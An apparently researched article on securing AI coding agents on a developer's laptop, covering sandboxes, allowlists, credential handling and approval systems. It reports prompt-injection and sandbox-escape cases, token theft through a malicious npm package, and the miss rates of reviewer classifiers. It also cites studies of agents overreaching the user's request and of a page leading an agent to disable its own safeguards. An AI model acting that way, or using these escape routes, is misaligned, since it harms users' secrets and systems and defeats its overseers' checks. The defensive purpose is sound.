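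The package was harmless for about a month. Then new versions began to run extra code at every start, before the tool itself loaded. The code read the file where Codex keeps its login tokens, scrambled the contents and sent them to an outside server. The server's address began with "sentry", the name of an error-reporting service that the tool also used, so a developer who looked at the network traffic would probably have mistaken the stolen data for error reports.

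Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the malicious part, because it was only in the version on npm. Eriksen found a comment in the package's leftover debugging files that confirmed the code was meant to send the tokens "always". Two Android apps from the same publisher installed the latest version of the package on the phone, and one of them had more than 10,000 installs.

The stolen file included a refresh token, which lets its holder obtain new short-lived tokens. Eriksen writes that it doesn't expire, so the short lifetime of the other credentials gave no protection. The outbound-only design didn't help either, because the theft used an outbound connection. Eriksen doesn't describe the thief controlling anyone's laptop, and OpenAI's QR pairing should make that harder, but the thief could still use whatever else the account had access to. If an account had no device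 check, a similar theft might also give the thief control of the laptop.

When Aikido contacted the author, the author posted that they had lost access to their npm account and asked Aikido to remove the package. They later replaced this post with a statement that didn't address the findings. A hijacked account is possible but hard to believe, because the server that received the tokens was in a domain called "anyclaw", and the author's own Android apps use the same name in their code.

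### Connecting the payment laptop

Before leaving for the train, the developer could go through this list:

- Install the agent from the vendor's own instructions, and avoid unofficial remote-control add-ons.
- Turn on a second login step for the vendor account, and for any Slack, GitHub or Linear account that can start work.
- With Claude Code, switch on Trusted Devices first and start the session afterwards. With Codex, scan the QR code in person, set the separate lock on the phone, and never read a pairing code to a caller.
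- Start the program in the shop's repository, not in the home folder.
- With Cursor, give the worker a clear name, register only the shop's repository and leave the live workspace off.
- Look through the list of connected devices, where the vendor provides one, and remove any that are unfamiliar.
- Send a harmless request from the phone, such as asking for the name of the current folder, and check that it arrives on the right machine.
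- Stop the worker or session once the payment test passes.

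## Limiting files, commands, credentials and network access

Device checks and account rules control who can send work to the laptop. They don't help when the developer's own request leads the agent to do damage, whether through overreach, a mistake or text planted in a file. The developer can reduce that damage by limiting what the agent can do. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. Fixing the payment test, for example, doesn't require the SSH key or the cloud login.

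*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of security in AI-assisted programming. It finds that risk grows with an agent's authority, while most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement, and it lists enforceable limits on authority as an unsolved research problem. Existing products differ widely in how they restrict agents. Of the eleven agents covered in *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), the simplest had limits only on cost and the number of steps. Codex had command rules, a reviewer model and a sandbox, which is a set of operating-system limits on the files and network addresses a command can use.

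A developer can restrict the folders an agent writes to, the commands it runs, the credentials it uses and the network addresses it reaches. If one limit fails, another can still prevent harm. For example, an agent that finds the production database password can't do much with it if it can't connect to the database.

### Writable folders

An agent's commands run as the developer, so they pass the operating system's usual permission check. A sandbox adds a second check. The agent program starts each command with restrictions attached, and the kernel (the core of the operating system, which handles all access to files and the network) blocks anything they don't permit. Any program the command starts inherits the same restrictions, so a script can't escape them by launching another script. The kernel checks only the file and the operation, so the model's justification for an action has no effect.

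Codex restricts commands differently on each operating system, according to OpenAI. On a Mac, it runs them through Apple's Seatbelt, with a profile that lists what the command may do. On Linux, a program called bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the disk, in which folders can be read-only, and a kernel feature called seccomp blocks selected requests to the kernel. Windows users can run the Linux version in Windows Subsystem for Linux or use a separate Windows sandbox.

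By default, a Codex command can write only to the current project folder and to temporary folders. Inside the project, `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` stay read-only. Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, stores its history and settings in `.git`, and the other two folders can hold the agent's own configuration. Because commits go into `.git`, the agent has to leave the sandbox to record one.

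NVIDIA gives good reasons to block writes elsewhere. A Mac runs the `.zshrc` file in the home folder each time the user opens a terminal, so an agent that can edit this file can make a command run later outside the sandbox. An attacker could also change the settings of Git or a download tool to send data to the wrong address.

These defaults stop the agent from changing the SSH key but not from reading it. Codex has a separate option to restrict read access, which matters as much as restricting writes when a laptop holds many credentials.

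### Reachable network addresses

The sandbox can also block a command's network access, as Codex does by default on a laptop. To allow only some addresses, Codex sends traffic through a proxy, a small program that checks each destination against a network allowlist.

Codex has separate switches for network access and the proxy, and developers can easily set only one. The proxy does nothing when network access is off. If network access is on but the proxy is off, commands can contact any address, even if the developer has listed permitted sites.

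An entry for `example.com` covers only that exact name. `*.example.com` covers names such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself. If one rule permits an address and another denies it, Codex denies it. By default the proxy also blocks the laptop's own services and private addresses, such as those of other machines in the office, even when a permitted name leads to one. Otherwise an attacker who owned a permitted name could point it at an internal server. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" because the address behind a name can change between the check and the connection. It recommends also using a firewall where this is a serious threat.

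Data can still leak through the services on an allowlist. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so if the agent can upload there, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes it post the shop's code to the attacker's repository. Attackers can also get data out by hiding it in the domain names that a program looks up, which is why NVIDIA advises restricting lookups to trusted servers.

### Why "allow python" permits almost anything

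With command rules, unlike a sandbox, the agent program compares a command's text with a list of patterns before running it. The patterns usually describe how the command begins. If the command matches an "allow" pattern, the program runs it without asking the developer.

A developer who is tired of approving Python scripts might add a rule that allows any command beginning with `python`. Because Python runs whatever code it receives, this rule allows a script that prints the payment total, but also one that deletes the home folder or uploads the SSH key. Rules for other languages, for the shell itself and for build tools that run project scripts have the same problem.

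Narrower command rules help less than one would expect. Suppose the developer allows only `pytest`, a program that runs Python tests. The agent can edit the test files, so it can run any Python code by putting it in a test. Only a sandbox can then limit what that code does.

Commands that look read-only can also be risky. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report flaws that their company, Pillar Security, found in several coding agents. One was that Codex treated `git show` as safe because it normally just displays a change, but with certain arguments and settings, Git commands can write files or start other programs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty. In January 2026, Pillar had disclosed another flaw, in Cursor's list of commands that could run without approval. Docker concludes that teams can't rely on every dangerous command producing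 an approval prompt.

A better rule checks the whole command, including its arguments and the folder it runs in. When one line contains several commands, it checks each one separately. Such rules help catch honest mistakes and decide which commands may run outside the sandbox, but they can't replace the sandbox for any command that executes code the agent can edit.

### Usable credentials

Keeping credentials off the laptop is the safest option, especially for logins used to deploy to production. For credentials that have to stay there, *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (2026) describes two kinds of protection.

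A developer can move secrets out of the project folder and have a helper load them into memory when a program needs them, so the agent can't come across them while reading files. A Codex setting also keeps keys the developer names from passing to the commands that the agent runs. But if the project's own program has the database password in memory, an agent that can edit the program can make it print the password.

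The other arrangement uses a broker, such as Infisical's Agent Vault, which adds the credential to outgoing web requests so that the agent's process never holds it. Like the proxy in Anthropic's hosted sessions, a broker prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. The developer should therefore give the broker a test key instead of a live one.

### OpenAI's internal configuration

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the main settings OpenAI uses for its own staff as of May 2026. Some are defaults in `config.toml`. Others are in `requirements.toml`, which administrators control and users can't override. Command rules have their own file. The last column adapts each line to the payment laptop.

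| OpenAI's setting | Effect | On the payment laptop |
|---|---|---|
| `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"` | A reviewer model answers requests to leave the sandbox | `"user"`, so that requests go to the developer's phone |
| `writable_roots = ["~/development"]` | Commands can write to every project in this folder | Remove it, leaving only the shop's repository |
| `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]` | Nobody can run Codex without a sandbox | Keep |
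| `allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]` | Searches return pages from OpenAI's stored index instead of live ones | Keep |
| `enabled = true` (network section) | Turns on the proxy | Keep, and turn on network access for commands |
| `allow_local_binding = true` | Commands can reach local and private addresses | `false`, with an exception for the test database |
| `denied_domains = ["pastebin.com"]` | Blocks a site where anyone can post text | Keep |
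| `allowed_domains = ["login.microsoftonline.com", "*.openai.com"]` | Commands can contact these sites without a question | Replace with the payment company's test address |
| `cli_auth_credentials_store` and `mcp_oauth_credentials_store`, both `"keyring"` | The operating system's password store holds the logins for Codex and its add-on tools | Keep |
| `forced_login_method = "chatgpt"` and `forced_chatgpt_workspace_id` | Staff must sign in through ChatGPT to the company's workspace | Keep if the company has a workspace |
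| Rule allowing `gh pr view` and `gh pr list` | Codex can look at proposed changes on GitHub, outside the sandbox, without asking | Remove |
| Rule allowing `kubectl get`, `describe` and `logs` | Codex can inspect the company's servers, outside the sandbox, without asking | Remove |
| `log_user_prompt = true`, `environment = "prod"`, and the log address and format | Codex sends a record of prompts and events, labelled "prod", to a log collector on the same machine | Use if someone will read the logs |

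Several of these lines allow more than they appear to. The writable folder contains all of an engineer's projects, so an agent working on one can damage the others. The `allow_local_binding` setting opens private network addresses as well as localhost (a computer's name for itself), although the comment beside it mentions only localhost. In an office, those addresses might include a database server.

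The command rules need the most care because they apply outside the sandbox. For example, `kubectl` manages Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Its `get` command only reads data, but that can include passwords stored on those servers if the engineer's login allows it. The output then goes into the model's prompt.

OpenAI has a security team that uses the Codex logs to investigate alerts, so it can let routine work through more freely than a developer whose laptop nobody is monitoring.

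### What the payment agent can no longer reach

Before leaving for the train, the developer moves the settings file with the production address out of the repository, because the agent has to be able to read files there, and leaves a copy with only the test database's address. If anyone ever committed the original, the company should also change the password. The developer then limits the agent's read access to the repository and the system files that the tests need.

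Codex has a command that runs any other command inside its sandbox, so the developer can test the limits. Printing the SSH key should fail, and the payment test should still start. If the test can't connect to its database, the sandbox may be blocking a Unix socket, a connection point that looks like a file. Local databases often use one, and it needs its own exception.

A request from the train runs under these settings, so commands inside the sandbox can no longer reach:

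- the SSH key, the saved cloud login, or the developer's photographs and documents
- the production database, because they have neither its password nor a route to it
- the company's cloud servers
- the developer's other projects
- the files that run when a terminal opens
- other machines on the home network
- any website except the payment company's test service.

The agent can still break the shop's code and wipe the test database, and everything it reads goes to OpenAI's servers. The limits also make some repairs harder. If the test fails because a library is out of date, the agent can't download the new version without asking. The sandbox doesn't restrict commands that the developer approves to run outside it.

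These settings work only for Codex, so a developer who uses Claude Code or a Cursor worker has to set up separate limits.

### Brightwave's host broker

A sandbox starts with a general-purpose shell and removes abilities. Another approach starts with none and grants narrow typed permissions, each of which names a kind of action and what it may act on, such as "read files in this folder". Brightwave, which sells AI research agents, built its product this way. Brightwave's own account, *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine*, explains the design in useful detail but gives no test results.

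The agent runs in the cloud and has no direct access to the laptop. It sends requests to a program on the laptop called the host broker, which never acts on its own initiative. A request to write a report would go through these steps:

1. The user picks a folder in the operating system's ordinary file window. This gives the agent permission to read files there and to add new ones.
2. The desktop app reports the choice to the broker over a control channel, which carries only decisions that a person has made.
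3. The agent asks to write the report. Its request arrives over a separate channel, and the broker treats everything on that channel as untrusted.
4. The broker looks for a permission that covers both the action and the folder. If it finds none, it refuses.
5. The broker writes the file but won't overwrite an existing one or follow a link out of the folder.

The agent can't send anything over the control channel. If text in a document causes the model to claim that the user has approved access to another folder, the claim arrives as an ordinary request and the broker refuses it. This protection depends on the desktop app sending control messages only after a real click, so an attacker who took over the app might be able to forge permissions.

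Shell commands need a separate, more explicit approval than the one given by picking a folder. The broker runs each command in an operating-system sandbox with no network access. If it can't set up the sandbox, it doesn't run the command. The agent can't access folders that store credentials, such as the one with the SSH key, even if the user approves it.

This would need some changes to suit the payment test. Fixing a bug means changing existing files, which the basic write permission forbids, and the test would need a connection to the payment company. Brightwave also keeps file contents out of the model's prompt when it moves files, but a coding agent has to read the code it is repairing. The separate channels and the refusal to run without a sandbox would be easier to apply to coding agents.

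### The CapScope experiment

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested typed permissions for coding agents. The system, CapScope, is for a team of agents in which a coordinator gives work to a runner that runs the tests, a patcher that edits the code and a verifier that reruns the tests.

Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the file names, but not the file contents, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as the upper limit for the whole task, so text that an agent reads later can't raise the limit. Each agent then gets a share of these permissions. For example, the runner can run tests but can't edit code.

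Formally, a permission in CapScope is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of action (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a condition on the call's arguments, such as "the path is inside `src/`". CapScope permits a tool call if the agent holds a permission with the right *e* whose *φ* is true for the call. A coordinator can pass on a permission only if every call it covers is also covered by a permission the coordinator already holds.

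In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a message in a test's output saying that a signing key has changed and that the agent should paste a new one into the source code. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins. A rule against dangerous commands wouldn't catch this, because editing source code is a normal part of the job. But the runner, the agent that reads the message, doesn't have write access.

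The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. The researchers hid instructions in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md (a file of instructions for agents), a skill file (a saved set of instructions for a type of task), a comment in the code, or the test output. The hidden instructions were to do something plausible but unnecessary, such as running one of the project's own scripts. The researchers ran every combination of project and hiding place three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs. After each run, they checked the disk for a marker that would be there only if the agent had followed the hidden instructions.

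| Permissions | Injected action carried out | Bugs fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the account can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

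The fixed list barely helped, but the researchers had chosen actions that such a list wouldn't name. The list did forbid access to SSH keys, so the result doesn't show that such lists are useless against theft. The last two rows offer a more informative comparison. Both systems set their limits before the agents read anything hostile, but the shared permissions let through eleven times as many attacks because they gave the runner the patcher's right to edit code.

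With CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of 75 runs, and CapScope blocked it in all but three. In those three, the injection came through AGENTS.md. Some permissions were wider than the subtask needed, and in other cases the planted text influenced how the coordinator described the work, and therefore which permissions it passed on.

The extra time came partly from agents repeating requests that CapScope had refused. Five runs hit the 15-minute limit, which raised the average; the median was 208 seconds. Of the seven failed repairs, only two happened because CapScope withheld a permission the task needed.

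The experiment covered small repairs and a single model, qwen3.5-flash, so the exact rates may not hold for large projects or stronger models. CapScope checks only the command an agent requests. A runner allowed to use `pytest` can still run any code in the test files, and permitted search commands can read files outside the folders an agent is supposed to see. Bouras and colleagues say these two gaps mean a sandbox is still necessary.

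### Git settings that ran programs before the trust question

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven command-line agents. The flaws let a repository run a program without approval, in some cases before the developer had said whether they trusted the folder. Git has a setting that names a helper program to find changed files faster. Heaton (2026) explains in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that this setting can be stored in the repository itself, and that agents call Git as soon as they start, to find out which branch they are on. Git then runs the helper with the developer's full rights.

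The sandbox didn't help, because the agent program made this call itself and sandboxed only the commands that the model chose. The helper ran before the developer accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code, and before the developer signed in to the agent Qwen Code. OpenAI published three security notices for similar faults in Codex, stating that the helper "runs outside Codex's command sandbox". Four of the eight flaws had no fix at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

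*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) traces the fault back to VS Code, a popular code editor whose developers fixed it in 2021. The company Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026 and Anthropic fixed it, but it returned in June, and a second route was still open on 1 September. Five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates of other people's earlier reports.

An attacker can't use this against someone who downloads a repository with Git in the normal way, because Git doesn't copy these settings. The repository has to arrive as a folder with the settings already inside, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports Manifold's advice that users check the Git settings of any project that arrives this way before they start an agent in it, and that toolmakers switch the helper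 off whenever their software calls Git in the background.

Manifold had reported a related fault to Cursor earlier in the summer, in which a repository's set-up command ran before Cursor asked whether the user trusted the repository. Cursor changed the order on 23 July, then closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor's reasons were that the user first had to open an attacker's repository and that the report did not show a way around the trust question. Manifold replied that opening repositories is what the product is for. Cursor published no security notice, so people on older versions had little reason to update.

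Even when the trust question comes first, a "yes" can permit more than the developer expects. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines code that can run after a developer trusts a project but before they type a request. Plugins are another risk. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent). Even if a user had pinned a plugin to one exact version, the plugin's owner could replace it with malicious code without the user clicking anything. The general fix is to check that the code about to run is the pinned version.

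### Trusted programs that act on the agent's files

An agent can also get around a sandbox without breaking its rules. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues reported seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's coding tool Antigravity. In most of them, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on that file.

A Python project often contains its own copy of the Python interpreter. In one case, Cursor's agent could replace this copy, and an editor extension then ran the replacement while looking for available versions of Python. In another, Antigravity's agent wrote a file of tasks that the editor later ran. Cursor had protected the `.git` folder, but a Git folder can have a different name. Pillar Security showed that the agent could create one elsewhere whose settings named a helper program, and the editor's Git extension then started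 that program.

Two of the flaws fit this pattern less closely. Antigravity's Mac sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. In Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the agent could contact Docker, which runs containers and has wide access to the computer, and have it do work that the sandbox would have blocked.

The repairs recommended by Cohen and colleagues address these causes:

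- Start the sandbox from "deny everything" and add what the task needs.
- Ask the user before the agent changes a file that can start a program.
- Run the editor's helpers under the same restrictions as the agent where possible.
- Block access to powerful local services such as Docker unless the task needs them.

Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. Google accepted two reports of flaws in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that the user would have to trust a malicious repository or be tricked. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the flaws. Anthropic had a similar problem that month with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reports that researchers reached files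 on the Mac from Cowork, and that Anthropic only partly fixed the problem.

The payment laptop is still somewhat exposed to this kind of fault. Codex protects `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, but not the folder where VS Code keeps its tasks. When the developer gets home, they should look through the changed files before opening the project in an editor.

### Built-in browsers and the Copilot CLI leak

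Many coding tools now include a web browser, which lets the agent look at the site it is working on but also exposes the agent to pages written by strangers. In autumn 2026 researchers described a group of flaws, named EMBRACE, in the browsers of Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* that a malicious page could steal credentials, reach local files and get an agent to turn off its own safeguards.

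The remedy for this kind of fault is to separate the browser from the developer's files and logins, and to keep safety settings where the agent can't change them. OpenAI's administrator-controlled file keeps the agent from changing the settings for Codex's sandbox modes, but it can't fix a flaw in the browser itself.

An agent can leak a secret by following instructions on a web page, even if the browser has no fault. In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI asked GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, to read a web page in autopilot mode, in which it works without stopping for approval. Heaton (2026) describes the result in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*. The page contained scrambled instructions, which safety filters couldn't read, and the means to unscramble them. The agent unscrambled the instructions and followed them. Within 28 seconds it had sent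 the contents of a file of production secrets to the researchers' server, and nothing on the screen showed this.

One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Copilot can choose the model automatically, so a user may not know which one is reading the page. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability and pointed to the user's own choice, much as Cursor and Google had done over malicious repositories. That position is hard to defend for a tool whose normal work includes reading web pages and other people's code. It also means users can't count on a fix and have to set the limits themselves.

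Limiting either the files the agent could read or the servers it could contact would have stopped this leak, whichever model was running. On the restricted payment laptop, the production settings file is no longer in the repository. The attacker's server isn't on the allowlist, so the agent would have to ask the developer for permission to contact it.

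## Deciding which actions need approval

An agent's request to leave the sandbox can reach the developer's phone as an approval prompt, which is a question to a person about one proposed action. The developer can instead let a reviewer model answer, or turn on bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. Claude Code's flag for bypass mode is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Codex calls its version Full Access, which also removes the sandbox.

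| | Approval prompts | Reviewer model | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | A separate model | The agent |
| Effect on the work | The agent waits for each answer | A short delay, and sometimes a block on a harmless action | None |
| Knowledge from outside the session | The developer may know that a server is live | Only what someone has written down for it | None |
| Usual failure | The developer approves without reading | The model misjudges what the user authorised | Nothing stops a harmful action |

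Claude Code used to prompt developers for approval by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, which uses a reviewer model, the default for new sessions on its personal and Team plans. As a result, many developers now have a reviewer model without having looked for one.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts pay less attention to each, an effect known as approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem to read plans more closely than commands, although the comparison isn't exact because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

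Many users also write rules that stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. In addition, 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

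*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users also let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in bypass mode.

Developers who are careful in other ways still often approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve something without close review, at 70% compared with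 43% of the others. This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permissions, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to approve an action that only reads. This preference protects files from damage but doesn't stop secrets from leaving the laptop.

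### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Auto mode sends only some actions to the reviewer. Anthropic describes the sorting as follows:

1. Actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching the code, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode sets aside broad rules such as the one for `python`.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the developer can review them later through version control.
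3. Shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and most other actions go to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

In the classifier's first stage, a model outputs a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the model processes the same information again and writes out its reasoning before giving a final decision. Keeping the first check brief limits the compute used, while the second check removes most of the false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

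The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent has written so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. It also removes all tool output, because an attacker's text would appear there. In the earlier example of a library with a planted instruction, the classifier would receive only a request to fix a test and a command that sends the shop's settings to an unknown server, which should be enough for it to block the command.

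Leaving out tool output also removes useful facts. A command to run a migration often doesn't include the database's address, because the program reads it from a settings file. The classifier then has no direct way to tell whether the command will change the test database or the production one. Anthropic accepts this limitation because, in its own tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching overreach.

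A separate scanner checks tool output for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent receives the output. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

By default the classifier trusts only the current repository, but a team can add its own servers and storage. More than twenty built-in rules block actions such as mass deletion, production releases and searches for spare credentials. Anthropic has since added information about where an upload is going and whether a command could discard unsaved work. It has also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders.

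Of the six tool calls in the payment test, only the two test runs would normally reach the classifier. The agent reads the settings file without review, so auto mode would not have kept the production password off Anthropic's servers. Auto mode might still stop the agent from using the password.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without asking for approval. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, for example to contact a new website, Auto-review has a separate Codex agent approve or deny the request based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect.

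This reviewer has more information than Anthropic's. It receives shortened tool output and can run its own read-only commands, according to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It can therefore look up which database an address belongs to, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With approval prompts, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three. The ratio depends on the task and the sandbox setup. The snapshot measures only convenience, because it doesn't include how many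 of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

OpenAI tested safety with made-up cases because dangerous actions are rare in its real traffic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overreach cases. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered that rate to 90.2%, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor.

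Neither company's reviewer catches every harmful action. On the restricted payment laptop, Codex could wipe the test database without a review, because the sandbox permits it. Claude Code in auto mode would send that command to its classifier, but if the classifier wrongly approved a command, it could do more damage than in Codex unless the developer had also turned on a sandbox.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

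Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is a controlled experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on projects set up for the study. The testers knew it was a coding study but didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

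The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved and allowed 6 that a person refused, so both rejected the command in 137 cases.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

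Auto mode and the testers caught 137 of the same commands, and neither caught 110 others. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. Adding one of these testers as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of fatigue, but it can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may also have had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and they had no production database to lose. A developer working on their own company's payment system would probably do better, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

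The experiment also comes from the company that sells auto mode, and every swapped command was clearly dangerous. Overreach is often harder to recognise because it can look like a sensible next step. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepts in the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a reviewer is better than constant prompts, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through.

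People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. But they had to judge only 18 actions, each described in plain language, which is far easier than judging shell commands for hours.

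Another group in Yan's experiment received prompts only for actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. The remaining participants wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved many of the requests, and blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Having a model refer doubtful actions to a person may therefore provide less protection than one would hope.

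*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling to reach a related conclusion, that a system that asks a tiring person about more actions can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. The result depends on assumptions about how people tire, but the fall from 17% to 5% makes it plausible.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

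These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because the safety system had flagged the sessions as suspicious. The model that graded them may also have made mistakes. A larger problem is that users choose their mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to checking commands by hand whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will have more chances to damage production, however well people review them. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it doesn't establish that the mode caused the difference.

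### The 17% miss rate

Anthropic's earlier test of the classifier used 52 real cases of overreach from its staff's sessions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, about nine. Its second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more overreach through. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the cases.

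With nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the cases all coming from one company or for Anthropic's changes to the classifier since March.

The risk grows if an agent overreaches repeatedly. If each attempt has a 17% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 61% (1 − 0.83⁵). Replacing 17% with the lower or upper end of its interval changes that chance to about 39% or 83%.

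Attempts in the same session probably aren't independent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. If it treats "fix the payment test" as permission to change a database, it may make the same mistake on the next attempt. The chance of at least one success would then be lower than 61%, but if one attempt succeeded, others would be more likely to succeed too.

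### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files, and deliberately left the exact targets unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all state-changing actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

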